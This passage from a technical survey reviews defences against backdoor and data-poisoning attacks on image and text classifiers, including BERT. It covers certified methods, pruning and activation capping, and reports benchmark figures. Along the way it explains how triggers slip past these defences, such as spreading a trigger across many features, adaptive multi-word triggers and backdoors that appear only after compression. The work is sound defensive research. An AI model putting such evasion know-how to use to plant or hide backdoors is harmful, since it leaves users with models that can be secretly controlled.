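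They tested this against eight attacks, four dirty-label and four clean-label, with poison fractions from 1.5% to 10%. To check the assumption, they used the true list of poisoned examples to compute the trigger's strength, then measured how well strength separated poisoned from clean examples (100 is perfect and 50 is chance). Seven attacks scored between 97.0 and 99.9. The eighth, a dirty-label attack with 5% poison, scored 60.9. With half of the data in each subset, the model had presumably already learned the trigger, so adding poisoned examples no longer changed its output and the measured strength was close to zero. Using 30% of the data in each subset raised the score to 99.34. This is an example of the first of the two gaps, because the backdoor was highly effective but not strong at the subset size the defender used to measure it.

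The full method, which has to find the poisoned examples without the list, separated them less cleanly, with scores from 74.4 to 95.5. Removing the top-scoring examples was still enough to counter every attack. Accuracy on triggered pictures ranged from 10.67% to 75.58% before the defence and from 83.13% to 85.06% after it. Clean accuracy fell by about 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

An earlier method, Inverse Self-Paced Learning, did slightly better than the strongest-feature method on six of the eight attacks and lost less clean accuracy. It assumes that training on poisoned examples doesn't help with clean ones. The strongest-feature method did better on the other two attacks, both clean-label, and by a wide margin on the one with 10% poison (84.66% accuracy on triggered pictures, compared with 71.27%). So its advantage is robustness across attacks, but it requires training 100,000 models.

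### Is strength a sounder basis than number?

For finding poisoned examples, the assumption that a backdoor has a strong effect is better justified than the assumption that it uses few features. In the 49-patch example, the total backdoor contribution *kb* must exceed 45*c* when the trigger covers four patches and 25*c* when it covers 24, while the contribution required from each patch falls from 11.25*c* to 1.04*c*. A successful attack therefore needs a large total effect, but that effect doesn't have to come from few features. Khaddaj and colleagues' measure treats the whole trigger as one feature, so spreading the trigger out doesn't automatically hide it. Their experiments don't test this advantage properly, because the triggers were a single black pixel, a 3-by-3 black square and a three-part pattern, rather than patterns over the whole picture.

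An attacker can also manipulate a trigger's strength. The average strength is the total rise in margin divided by the number of poisoned examples, *P*, so an attacker who poisons five times as many examples for the same final effect cuts the average to a fifth. Natural features with that many examples may be weak for the same reason, so the assumption compares only features of equal size. The defender, however, then has to find the right subset size for each attack.

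Capping is different because useful natural features also have large total effects. A defender who limited the effect of every strong pattern would limit deer antlers as well as red squares. A cap on individual features can spare the antlers if their evidence is spread over many features while the trigger's is concentrated in a few. The number of backdoor features therefore matters for capping, and knowing that the trigger is strong is not enough.

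## Proofs: guarantees that hold while most features are clean

Some defences set a limit on how many features an attacker can alter, and prove that no attack within the limit changes the model's prediction on a given input. Each proof, called a certificate, covers one input, so researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which the proof succeeds.

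### PatchGuard: deleting the strongest region

Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) designed *PatchGuard* to defend against patches that an attacker adds to a picture at test time to fool a network that nobody has tampered with. They did not design it for backdoors, but a patch trigger raises the same question of how a few corrupted features can outweigh many clean ones.

An image classifier such as ResNet-50 computes a grid of local features, each of which provides some evidence for every class, and then averages them. Each local feature depends on a region of 483 by 483 pixels, which is larger than the picture, so even a small patch can affect most of the grid. When Xiang and colleagues put a patch over 3% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures, the share of local features that favoured a wrong class rose from 59.9% to 84.4%, and 99.9% of the final predictions were wrong. The patch also produced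 some extremely large values, which averaging does not limit.

PatchGuard therefore uses networks whose local features each see only a small region. One of these, BagNet-17, has a grid of 26 by 26 features that each see 17 by 17 pixels. The number of features that a patch can reach along each side of the grid is at most

w = ⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉,

where *p* is the width of the patch, *r* the width of the region that a feature sees, and *s* the distance between neighbouring regions. A square patch that covers 2% of a 224-pixel-wide picture is about 32 pixels wide, and BagNet-17's regions are 8 pixels apart, so *w* = 6. The patch can reach at most 36 of the 676 features, or about 5%. If all clean features contributed equally, each corrupted feature would have to contribute nearly 18 times as much as a clean one to change the prediction.

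The next step, robust masking, removes these large contributions. For each class, the algorithm does the following:

1. It takes the evidence for that class from every local feature and replaces negative values with zero.
2. It slides a *w*-by-*w* window over the grid and finds the position with the most evidence.
3. It deletes the evidence in that window and adds up the rest.

The prediction is the class with the highest remaining total.

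To see why this works, let *t* be the evidence for any wrong class outside the region the patch can reach, and *e* the evidence for it inside. The attacker can make *e* as large as they like but can't change *t*. The algorithm deletes the window with the most evidence for that class. The deleted evidence, *e′*, is at least *e*, so the remaining total, *t* + *e* − *e′*, can't exceed *t*.

At worst, the attacker can reduce all the true class's evidence in the patch's region to zero. The algorithm then deletes one more window, and the remaining evidence is a lower bound on the true class's total. If this lower bound is at least *t* for every wrong class and every position of the patch, the picture is certified.

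By default, the algorithm deletes a window for every class even when there is no patch. Xiang and colleagues also tried deleting the window only if it held more than a set share of a class's evidence. They tested this on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. With a 40% threshold, certified accuracy against a 2% patch fell from 86.7% to 68.0%, because an attacker can stay just below the threshold. Clean accuracy rose only from 95.0% to 95.3%.

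Most of the cost in clean accuracy comes from the small regions:

| Dataset and patch size | ResNet, clean | BagNet, clean | PatchGuard with BagNet, clean | PatchGuard with BagNet, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette, 2% | 99.6% | 95.9% | 95.0% | 86.7% |
| ImageNet, 2% | 76.1% | 56.5% | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2.4% | 97.0% | 85.4% | 83.9% | 47.3% |

On ImageNet, switching from ResNet to BagNet lowers accuracy by almost 20 percentage points, and masking lowers it by about two more. A different network with small regions did better on CIFAR-10, with 84.6% clean and 57.7% certified accuracy.

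Xiang and colleagues also compared masking with capping. Clipped BagNet, an earlier defence, squeezes each local value into the range from −1 to 1 before adding them up. Against a 3% patch on ImageNette, its certified accuracy was 45.9%, compared with PatchGuard's 83.0%. Masking can delete attacker's evidence that a cap would leave partly in the total. But PatchGuard's networks were also trained in a way designed to improve the certificates, so masking may not account for the whole difference.

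Besides a clean majority, PatchGuard's proof requires that the corrupted features all lie in one window and that the defender know an upper limit on the size of the patch. Under those conditions, the proof should also apply to a backdoored network, because it does not depend on how the weights were produced. A patch trigger could not change the prediction on a picture that has a certificate. But the accuracies in the table are for networks trained on clean data, and training on poisoned data might leave fewer pictures with certificates. The proof also doesn't cover any harm that poisoning does to predictions on clean pictures.

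### Feature partition aggregation: one vote per set of features

*Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) gives a single guarantee that covers changes to both the training data and the test input. Its method, feature partition aggregation, divides the input features (pixels in a picture or columns in a table) into sets that don't overlap and trains a separate submodel on each set. The submodels then vote on the class.

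Suppose an attacker alters one pixel position in every training picture and in the test picture. Only one submodel uses that position, so at most one vote changes. Poisoning more training examples, even all of them, doesn't affect the guarantee, because it is based on the number of altered features rather than the number of examples that contain them. A feature that the attacker alters in both training and testing counts once.

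If the leading class has *c*₁ votes and the runner-up has *c*₂, each vote that moves from one to the other reduces the gap by two. The prediction is therefore safe as long as the number of altered features is at most

r = ⌊(c₁ − c₂ − τ)/2⌋,

where τ is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. With 50 submodels split 38 to 12, the gap is 26. Thirteen changed votes make it 25 to 25, so the ensemble tolerates 13 altered features if the leader wins ties and 12 if it doesn't. Hammoudeh and Lowd settle ties in favour of the class with the lower number.

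This argument holds no matter how the features interact within a submodel, so it avoids the additive model's difficulty with nonlinear layers. However, features in different sets can't interact at all. This makes a trigger that works only when all of its pixels are present harder to learn if those pixels go to different submodels, but it also makes clean patterns that span several sets harder to learn.

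The guarantee also requires far more than a clean majority. For CIFAR-10, Hammoudeh and Lowd used 115 submodels in the configuration with the best median result. Even if all 115 agreed, the simple voting rule would tolerate at most 57 altered pixels out of 1,024, or less than 6%. Most pictures do not get a unanimous vote, and the certified numbers are much smaller:

| Dataset | Input features | Median number of altered features tolerated | Accuracy |
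|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 pixels | 13 | 62.4% |
| MNIST | 784 pixels | 12 | 87.2% |
| Weather | 128 columns | 4 | 76.1% |
| Ames | 352 columns | 3 | 65.5% |

The median includes misclassified inputs, which count as zero. A Weather prediction is correct if it is within 3°C of the true temperature, and an Ames prediction is correct if it is within 15% of the house's price. The two image results use a second round of voting between the top two classes; without it, the medians are 11 and 9. Randomized ablation, an earlier method that covers only test-time changes, had medians of 10, 10, 1 and 1.

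On CIFAR-10, the method certified 41.0% of predictions against 25 altered pixels anywhere in the picture, even if the attacker alters the same pixels in all 50,000 training pictures. PatchGuard certified up to 57.7% against a single square patch of about the same size, but only for changes made at test time.

### What changed labels do to the guarantee

All of these numbers apply only if the attacker leaves the training labels alone. Every submodel trains on all the labels, so in the worst case one changed label could alter every vote. The guarantee doesn't cover the red-square attack, however small the square is, because the attack relabels 500 pictures.

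Hammoudeh and Lowd describe two ways to fix this. The defender can divide both the training examples and the features among the submodels, or give each submodel its features for all examples but only a share of the labels. In both cases a changed label reaches only one submodel, and for the guarantee to hold, the total number of altered features and changed labels must not exceed *r*.

For an attack with 500 changed labels and a 3-by-3 trigger, that sum is 509. The defence would need at least 1,018 submodels, all in agreement, to tolerate it. Each would train on about one pixel of each CIFAR-10 picture and about 50 labels. The repaired guarantee is sound, but it doesn't seem useful against ordinary dirty-label attacks.

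### TextGuard: groups of words

*TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to text. A hash function, which always gives the same number for the same word, assigns each word to one of *m* groups. The method splits every training text into *m* shorter texts, one for each group, and gives each the original label. It then trains one classifier per group. At test time, it splits the new text the same way, and the classifiers vote.

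A trigger word always falls into the same group, wherever it appears and however many training texts contain it. A trigger made of |*e*| different words can therefore corrupt at most |*e*| classifiers, and the prediction is safe if

|e| ≤ (votes for the leader − votes for the runner-up − τ)/2.

If all seven classifiers agree, the vote tolerates three trigger words, but if they split 5 to 2, it tolerates only one. The method also sorts the words in each group into a fixed order, so an attacker cannot use word order as a trigger.

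Pei and colleagues tested this on HSOL, a collection of toxic and ordinary messages, with seven groups and 10% of the training texts poisoned. They used a mixed-label attack, which takes texts from any class and gives them all the target label. On messages outside the target class, accuracy was 76.1% without a trigger. Certified accuracy was 56.2% for one trigger word, 32.2% for two and 12.3% for three. With seven classifiers, the guarantee covers at most three trigger words, so certified accuracy is zero for four. An undefended classifier's accuracy was 96.9% without a trigger and 0.1% with one trigger word.

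With more groups, the defence would tolerate longer triggers, but each classifier would get fewer words. HSOL messages average about 14 words, so with seven groups each classifier gets about two words per message.

These results are weaker against attacks that change labels. Each shorter text keeps the label of the original, so a changed label reaches every group, as it does in feature partition aggregation. Pei and colleagues therefore compare the attacked model with one trained on the changed labels but without the trigger. Their proof shows that the trigger adds nothing to the harm from the labels, but it does not limit that harm. Accuracy without a trigger fell from 76.1% to 39.0% as the poison fraction rose from 10% to 30%. They chose the texts to relabel at random, and an attacker who chose them carefully might do more damage. Clean-label attacks change no labels, so they avoid this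 problem, and the certified accuracy for one trigger word rises to 64.2%.

### Deep partition aggregation: a limit on poisoned examples

Feature partition aggregation adapts an earlier method that divides the training examples instead of the features. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, use a hash function to split the training set into separate parts, train a classifier on each, and combine the classifiers' predictions by vote. Each example the attacker inserts or deletes affects one classifier, regardless of the example's content or label. Altering an existing example counts as one deletion and one insertion.

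This method makes no assumption about the number of backdoor features. The trigger can cover the whole picture, but the number of poisoned examples must be small. Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test pictures against more than 500 inserted examples on MNIST, but against only nine on CIFAR-10. Placing the red square in 500 CIFAR-10 pictures would far exceed the limit of nine.

Text datasets show the difference between the two kinds of limit. Pei and colleagues tested deep partition aggregation and TextGuard on the same tasks, with a one-word trigger and 1% of the training texts poisoned. Deep partition aggregation had a certified accuracy of 12.4% on HSOL and zero on both a film review dataset and a news dataset. TextGuard's certified accuracy was 62.3%, 39.0% and 75.9% respectively. In HSOL, 1% is about 58 texts, so deep partition aggregation would need at least 116 classifiers,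 each trained on about 50 texts. TextGuard needs only a few groups because a single trigger word corrupts one group, no matter how many texts contain it.

Deep partition aggregation also protects only the training data. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) therefore states that the method covers backdoors if the trigger would fail without poisoned training data. Khaddaj and colleagues' tennis ball trigger violates this condition because it works on clean models.

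*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantees of deep partition aggregation by using each example to train several classifiers. There may be little room for further gains of this kind. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an upper limit on the amount of poison that any learning method can withstand. If the conjecture is right, deep partition aggregation comes within a constant factor of that limit, provided its classifiers learn from as few examples as possible.

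### Beyond the bound

The guarantee doesn't cover an attack that exceeds the limit, but such an attack may still fail. In the vote of 38 to 12, an attacker who alters 14 features can win only if the changes reach at least 13 of the submodels that support the leading class and nearly all of those submodels switch to the runner-up. If all 14 features belong to one submodel, at most one vote changes. Hammoudeh and Lowd's bound is exact only for an attacker who can change any submodel's vote as they choose by altering one feature.

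Pei and colleagues tested TextGuard against an adaptive attacker who knew how it worked and chose three trigger words from three different groups. The attack succeeded on 23.2% of HSOL messages and failed on the other 76.8%, although the certified accuracy for three words was only 12.3%. Part of this difference arises because the version they tested splits up only suspicious words and gives each classifier the whole test message. This makes the classifiers more accurate, but the proof no longer applies.

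The same version did less well against a trigger that consists of a sentence structure. An attacker plants this trigger by paraphrasing whole messages, which can add and remove many words. On HSOL, the attack success rate was 44.2% with 10% poison and 60.6% with 30%, compared with 12.1% and 20.9% for single trigger words.

A certificate guarantees that an attack within the limit doesn't change the prediction, but the prediction may still be wrong. With feature partition aggregation, a user can calculate *r* from the votes of a system that an attacker may already have poisoned. If no change to *r* features can alter the prediction, then undoing the attacker's changes can't alter it either. But the user has to assume that the attacker altered no more than *r* features, and can't check this from the votes. A Blend trigger that covers a whole CIFAR-10 picture alters all 1,024 pixels, so even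 a unanimous vote provides no guarantee against it.

### Limits on the size of the change

Some recent certificates limit the size of the attacker's changes instead of the number of features they affect. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) covers training and test changes together by adding randomness to both stages. For example, it combines deep partition aggregation with random noise on the test input. The model predicts the class that comes up most often over many random runs.

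The proof borrows a measure from differential privacy, a field that studies how much a change in the data can affect a random procedure. Suppose that no attack within the limit can reduce the probability *p* of any outcome below e^(−ε)(*p* − δ). If the leading class has probability *p*₁ and the runner-up has *p*₂, the prediction is safe when

e^(−ε)(p₁ − δ) + e^(−ε)(1 − p₂ − δ) > 1.

The first term is the lowest probability the leader can have after the attack. The second is the lowest probability that the runner-up does *not* come up. If they add up to more than 1, the leader must still be ahead. With *p*₁ = 0.8, *p*₂ = 0.15 and δ = 0.01, the sum is about 1.47 for ε = 0.1, so the prediction is certified. For ε = 0.5, the sum is about 0.99, which is just too low. The full method improves on this by choosing the best pair of ε and δ separately for each term.

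When the noise on the test input is Gaussian, the limit applies to the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a trigger that changes *k* values by *d* each has size *d*√*k*. As in the least-squares model of training, a narrow, strong trigger and a wide, faint one are equivalent if *kd*² is the same, so the certificate does not depend on a clean majority. It also covers triggers that would work without poisoned training data, but only if they are below the size limit.

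Such methods have certified only small changes. RAB, an earlier method, adds noise to the training data, and its guarantee covers changes up to a limited total size across the training set. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that this total is at most 3 on CIFAR-10, which an attacker could exceed by completely changing as few as three pixels in the entire training set.

*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) instead assumes limits on the number of poisoned examples and the size of the change to each one. Against clean-label backdoors on a version of MNIST with only the digits 1 and 7, its method kept a certified accuracy of over 45% with 2% of the training data poisoned, while RAB's certificates became trivial above 0.5%. This is a clear improvement, but on an easy task. More noise would let the method tolerate larger changes but make the underlying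 classifier less accurate, leaving fewer predictions with a large enough margin to certify.

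## Experiments with defences that look for a few unusually strong features

Most defences against backdoors come without a proof. Many start with a small set of clean images or texts and a trained network that may contain a backdoor. They look for channels, neurons or class scores that react more strongly than the ordinary task requires, then remove or weaken them. The idea goes back at least to Fine-Pruning (2018), which removes neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs. Most of the methods below date from 2022 to 2024.

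### Pruning channels that stand out

To prune a channel, a defender sets its weights to zero so that it contributes nothing. The defender must choose the right channels without knowing the trigger. In 2022, Zheng, Tang and colleagues, who had earlier pruned channels by their sensitivity, proposed two further tests in *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*. They studied each channel's pre-activation, the largest value the channel computes anywhere in a picture before the ReLU. In most channels, these values follow roughly the same bell curve with and without the trigger. In a backdoor channel, the values from triggered pictures form a second bell curve some distance from the first.

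The entropy test is for a defender who has the poisoned training set but doesn't know which pictures are poisoned:

1. Run the training set through the network and record every channel's pre-activations.
2. Rescale each channel's values to an average of 0 and a variance of 1.
3. Compute the differential entropy of each channel's values. Among all distributions with the same variance, the bell curve has the highest entropy, so a mixture of two separate bell curves scores lower.
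4. Prune the channels whose entropy is more than three standard deviations below their layer's average.

The divergence test needs only the network and some clean pictures. It relies on batch normalisation, a common type of layer that records the average *m* and variance *s*² of each channel's values during training. If the training data contained triggered pictures, these records describe the mixture. The defender measures the average μ and variance σ² on clean pictures and computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two bell curves:

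D = ln(s/σ) + (σ² + (μ − m)²)/(2s²) − 1/2.

*D* is zero if the two curves match. The defender prunes channels whose *D* is more than three standard deviations above the layer's average.

Suppose that 10% of the training pictures carry the trigger, and that it shifts a channel by five standard deviations without changing the spread. The recorded average is then off by 0.5 and the recorded variance is 3.25 instead of 1, so *D* is about 0.28. With the same poison fraction, a shift of one standard deviation gives a *D* of 0.006. At a poison fraction of 1%, the larger shift gives 0.012. The test therefore works best on channels that react strongly to the trigger, in networks trained on a large fraction of poisoned pictures.

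The backdoor channels must also be few. Zheng and colleagues say they treat backdoor channels as outliers because they expect these to be far fewer than the channels in a layer. As with pruning by sensitivity, a threshold of three standard deviations can flag at most a tenth of a layer's channels. If a backdoor spreads evenly over more channels than that, the test finds none of them, no matter how strongly they react.

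Against seven attacks on CIFAR-10, all with 10% poison, the entropy test cut the average attack success rate from 98.3% to 2.5%, and the divergence test, with 500 clean pictures, cut it to 3.2%. Clean accuracy fell from 94.3% to 93.8% and 93.9% respectively. The entropy test did worst against Refool (8.9%), whose trigger looks like the reflection of another picture in a window. The divergence test did worst against a clean-label attack (7.0%), followed by Refool (6.5%). On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, Refool was the hardest attack for both tests. The entropy test cut its success rate from 80.6% to 17.1%, and the divergence test cut it to 23.8%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that Refool's two bell curves lie closer together. If so, the tests fail, as expected, because the backdoor channels react less strongly.

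### Weights that the ordinary task doesn't explain

Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, look at a channel's weights instead of its responses. Training usually includes weight decay, which shrinks weights that do little to reduce the error. A channel with large weights should therefore matter for clean accuracy. If removing such a channel hardly affects clean accuracy, its weights may serve a backdoor.

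Their method has four steps:

1. Train a copy of the network to get clean pictures wrong, while also shrinking its weights. This weakens clean channels faster than backdoor channels.
2. Give every channel in the copy a multiplier between 0 and 1. Adjust the multipliers to restore clean accuracy, with a penalty on each one in proportion to the size of its channel's weights.
3. Give every channel in the original network a multiplier between 1 and 2, and raise the multipliers as far as clean accuracy allows. The multipliers of channels that are essential to the ordinary task rise most.
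4. Add each channel's two multipliers together and prune the 30 channels with the lowest totals.

The first step deals with attacks whose backdoor channels have small weights. Without it, these channels would be hard to tell apart from channels that do nothing useful. Two such attacks are DFST, which gives pictures a sunlit look, and LIRA, which trains a network to add faint changes to each picture.

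Using 500 clean CIFAR-10 images, the method reduced the average success rate of ten attacks from 99.4% to 4.0%, while clean accuracy fell from 92.9% to 92.2%. On a 12-class subset of ImageNet, the average success rate of six attacks fell from 96.7% to 4.5%, and clean accuracy fell from 89.6% to 88.7%. The CIFAR-10 network, ResNet-18, has several thousand channels, so 30 channels are less than 1% of the total. This is fairly direct evidence that removing a few channels can disable many standard backdoors.

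The method did less well in some cases. The DFST attack still succeeded 20.4% of the time. When the attacker had poisoned only 250 pictures with a patch, the method cut the attack's success rate from 99.1% to 10.4%, but also cut clean accuracy from 92.4% to 85.8%.

A later evaluation mostly confirmed these results. Yang, Xu and colleagues, in *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (2026), tested magnitude-based pruning against nine attacks on CIFAR-10 and found an average attack success rate of 3.4%. The rate for DFST was 20.2%, almost the same as in the original experiments. Clean accuracy fell by 2.3 percentage points, compared with 0.7 originally.

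The earlier method of pruning by sensitivity did worse when others tested it. Li and colleagues found that it reduced Blend's success rate to 1.7%, in line with the original result, but left DFST at 58.8%, LIRA at 60.6% and FC, an attack that works through the network's internal features, at 65.9%.

### Capping large activations

Pruning removes whole channels, so it can damage the ordinary task if the backdoor shares channels with it. *UNIT* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2024) shows this for a network with a reflection backdoor, where attack success rate and clean accuracy fell together as more neurons were pruned. A cap instead replaces a neuron's activation *h* with the smaller of *h* and a bound *z*, so the neuron keeps working normally and loses only the excess. The hard part is setting the bounds without any triggered pictures.

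Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection*, choose bounds that limit the network's margins. They reason that a trigger must overcome the evidence for the true class, so a backdoored network can produce unusually large margins in favour of the target class. Their method, MMAC, works as follows:

1. Set all bounds to 1, with one bound for each channel.
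2. For each class, start from random images and change their pixels to make the capped network's margin for that class as large as possible.
3. Adjust the bounds to reduce the sum of two quantities. One is the mean squared difference between the capped and original networks' class scores on clean pictures, and the other is λ times the average margin found in step 2.
4. If the capped network's accuracy on clean pictures is above a set level, such as 95%, raise λ. Otherwise lower it.
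5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, generating new images every few rounds.

The network's weights stay the same, and the defender doesn't need to guess the trigger or the target class. For the results below, the defender had 50 clean CIFAR-10 images, though Wang and colleagues don't specify whether that is in total or per class.

| Attack | Success rate before | Success rate after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
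|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 99.41% | 2.21% | 91.63% | 88.42% |
| Translucent patch | 95.08% | 4.00% | 91.57% | 88.23% |
| Clean-label patch | 94.13% | 1.74% | 88.68% | 86.21% |
| Different trigger for each picture | 94.26% | 1.70% | 90.65% | 88.98% |
| WaNet, which warps the picture | 96.25% | 4.24% | 90.94% | 88.00% |
| Chessboard pattern | 99.26% | 26.19% | 91.26% | 87.92% |

The cap also lowered the accuracy of networks without a backdoor from 91.41% to 87.47%.

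The chessboard pattern changes every pixel by 3 brightness levels out of 255. Its success rate after the defence averages 26%, with a standard deviation of 36 percentage points across networks, so the cap worked well on some networks and poorly on others. Wang and colleagues found that this trigger raises activations only slightly above their normal levels, which leaves little excess for a cap to remove. Changing the whole image is not enough to explain the failure, because WaNet also does this and the cap reduced its success rate to about 4%.

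The cap affects the chessboard trigger even when the trigger still changes the prediction. In an extension called MMDF, the defender compares the margin of the original prediction in the capped and uncapped networks. If the margin shrinks much more than it does for clean pictures, the defender treats the picture as triggered and picks the capped network's best answer other than the original prediction. This lowered the chessboard's success rate to 0.45%, with a clean accuracy of 89.12%. However, ruling out the target class didn't always recover the right answer, and the network classified only 67% of pictures with the pattern correctly.

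### A separate bound for every neuron

Cheng and colleagues make their bounds as tight as clean accuracy allows. They start each neuron's bound at four standard deviations above its average activation on clean pictures, then adjust the bounds to reduce the classification error plus α times the sum of all the bounds. After each step, they check accuracy on a held-out fifth of the clean pictures. If it has fallen by more than 2 percentage points, they halve α, and otherwise they double it. After about 50 steps, they keep the tightest bounds that met the accuracy limit.

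To show why each neuron needs its own bound, they also tried a single rule for all neurons on a network with a DFST backdoor, which had a success rate of 99.77%. Capping every neuron at 3.5 standard deviations above its average reduced the success rate to 20%, with a clean accuracy of 90%. Capping at 1.5 reduced it to 4%, but clean accuracy fell to 40%. Separately adjusted bounds also reduced it to 4%, with a clean accuracy of 91.6%. This would be expected if some neurons carry much more of the backdoor than others. However, the adjusted bounds were also chosen to keep classification accurate, so the comparison doesn't establish that this is the reason.

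With 5% of the CIFAR-10 training set as clean data (2,500 pictures), UNIT reduced the average success rate of 14 attacks from 98.39% to 3.20%. Clean accuracy fell from 94.26% to 91.77%. Its weakest result was against Adap-Blend, an attack that makes poisoned and clean pictures look similar inside the network. UNIT reduced that attack's success rate from 82.80% to 15.03%, but only to 58.57% when it had just 50 clean pictures. Cheng and colleagues also report that UNIT falls short against two newer clean-label attacks, NARCISSUS and COMBAT. They suggest that these attacks change activations too subtly for the bounds to catch.

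They compared UNIT with plain fine-tuning, which continues training on the clean pictures and doesn't look for strong neurons. Fine-tuning cut WaNet's success rate from 99.80% to 2.85%, almost as low as UNIT's 2.44%. UNIT's success against WaNet is therefore weak evidence that large activations made the backdoor work. Its results on other attacks are better evidence. Fine-tuning left the reflection attack with a success rate of 74.77%, compared with 6.63% for UNIT. For SIG, a clean-label attack that adds faint stripes to the whole picture, the rate was 63.94% after fine-tuning and 1.74% after UNIT.

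### Intervals in text models

In *BadActs*, Yi, Chen and colleagues (2024) extend capping to BERT, a language model that they trained to classify texts. BERT's neurons can deviate in either direction, so each needs a lower and an upper bound. The method starts with wide bounds and narrows them while keeping the class scores on clean texts close to their original values and limiting the loss of accuracy to about 3%.

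BadActs applies the intervals only to suspicious texts, to protect clean accuracy. The defender measures each neuron's average and standard deviation on clean texts. A new text's score is the share of neurons that stay within three standard deviations of their averages. Texts that score below a threshold count as suspicious, and the defender sets the threshold so that 20% of clean texts fall below it.

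Yi and colleagues tested four kinds of trigger on four datasets, with 20% of the training texts poisoned. Averaged over the datasets, the attack success rates were:

| Trigger | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100.0% | 9.9% |
| A fixed sentence | 100.0% | 15.5% |
| Biblical style | 90.2% | 35.7% |
| Sentence structure | 98.5% | about 35% |

Average clean accuracy fell only from 93.5% to 93.1%. Two earlier defences that delete suspicious words barely worked against the style and structure triggers. BadActs did much better, but these attacks still succeeded at a substantial rate.

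Part of the attack success rate that remains after the defence isn't due to the backdoor. Rewriting a text to fit a style or structure can distort its meaning, and when there are only two classes, every resulting error counts as a success for the attacker. On HSOL, a model without a backdoor misclassified 39.7% of the texts with the sentence structure trigger, and BadActs left a success rate of 46.3%, so most of that rate can be explained without the backdoor. On a dataset of film reviews, a clean model misclassified only 19.6% of the texts in biblical style, but BadActs left a success rate of 57.7%, so the backdoor had clearly survived.

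The method for finding suspicious texts works best when the backdoor disturbs many neurons. The version of BERT that Yi and colleagues used has 12 layers with 768 output neurons each, or 9,216 in total. If activations follow a bell curve, about 25 neurons will be out of range for an ordinary clean text. A trigger that affected five neurons would hardly change the count, however extreme their activations. Detection worked well in practice, with a random triggered text scoring as more suspicious than a random clean one 95.8% of the time on average. This suggests that the triggers disturbed far more than a handful of neurons, though the disturbed neurons may still have been a minority.

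### Widening the margin

Yang and colleagues take an approach that depends less on individual neurons. A trigger works by raising the target class's score above all others. If the target class normally trails far behind, the same rise might not be enough. Their method, Logit-Margin Repulsion, first has to identify the target class:

1. Train the network to get clean pictures wrong until its accuracy is close to chance. The backdoor largely survives this, so the network's predictions lean towards the target class. The class with the highest average log-probability is the suspect.
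2. Train on clean pictures from the other classes and penalise any picture for which the suspected class comes too close to the lead. With *z_c* as the score of the suspected class and *z_j* as the scores of the others, the penalty is max(0, *z_c* − max *z_j* + 3). It disappears once the suspected class trails the best other class by at least 3. A smaller penalty encourages the true class to lead its closest rival by 0.5.
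3. Find the inputs to the final layer whose weights for the suspected class changed most in step 2, and prune them.
4. Fine-tune on clean pictures from all classes, to restore accuracy on the suspected class.

Yang and colleagues report that the first step found the right class in all their tests. The average success rate of nine attacks on CIFAR-10 fell from 96.80% to 0.53%, and clean accuracy fell from 95.55% to 95.03%. The success rate of DFST, which had stayed at about 20% after magnitude-based pruning, fell to 0.70%. On ImageNet, the average success rate of seven attacks fell from 94.18% to 0.68%, with clean accuracy almost unchanged at 82.26%. Yang and colleagues took their clean pictures from the test set, so the accuracy figures may be slightly too high.

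Varying the margin gives some evidence about why the method works. Yang and colleagues lowered the learning rate until ordinary fine-tuning no longer removed a BadNets backdoor, which still had a success rate of 92.70%. They then added the penalty on the suspected class, and margins of 1, 2, 5 and 10 reduced the success rate to 69.57%, 42.77%, 35.97% and 4.84% respectively. But leaving out that penalty and keeping only the small general margin also reduced it, to 9.83%. In a vision transformer, the general margin alone left a success rate of 64.91%, compared with 3.36% for a margin of 10 against the suspected class. The margin against the suspected class therefore seems essential in the vision transformer but not in the first network.

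The training also seems to have weakened the network's response to the trigger, so widening the gap may not be the whole explanation either. In a sample of 2,000 triggered pictures, the original network misclassified all of them. After the defence, it misclassified 387, compared with 386 in the matching sample of clean pictures. Both samples include an unusually large share of the network's errors. If the trigger had kept its full strength and only the gap had widened, it would probably have caused at least some additional errors.

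The same defence also works on backdoors that show no effect until a user compresses the network. In one such attack, the trigger succeeded on 0.40% of pictures in the full network and on 99.99% after the user pruned half of it. A defender who examines the full network may find no abnormally strong response. Yang and colleagues applied each defence to the full network, compressed it and then tested the trigger. Across three such attacks, Logit-Margin Repulsion reduced the average success rate from 99.77% to 0.72%. Yang and colleagues describe magnitude-based pruning as having limited effectiveness here, but in their tests it reduced the average to 2.14%, with a loss of about 4 percentage points in clean accuracy.

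Averages from different papers are a poor basis for ranking these defences, because reported results for the same defence can vary widely. For Fine-Pruning against BadNets on CIFAR-10, Zheng and colleagues report a remaining attack success rate of 2.97%, Cheng and colleagues 3.52%, Yang and colleagues 4.04%, Li and colleagues 25.31% and Wang and colleagues 86.49%. Wang and colleagues' version did not change the remaining weights, which probably explains their much higher figure. Differences in the patches, the amount of clean data and the settings may account for the rest of the variation.

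### Few, strong or both

The defences rely on different parts of the idea that a backdoor consists of a few strong features:

| Defence | Must the backdoor features be few? | Must they be strong? |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy and divergence pruning | Yes, roughly under a tenth of a layer's channels | Yes, in how far the trigger shifts each channel |
| Magnitude-based pruning | Yes, since it removes only 30 channels | Yes, in weights that the ordinary task doesn't explain |
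| MMAC, UNIT and the intervals in BadActs | Yes, if the cap alone is to stop the attack | Yes, in each neuron's activation |
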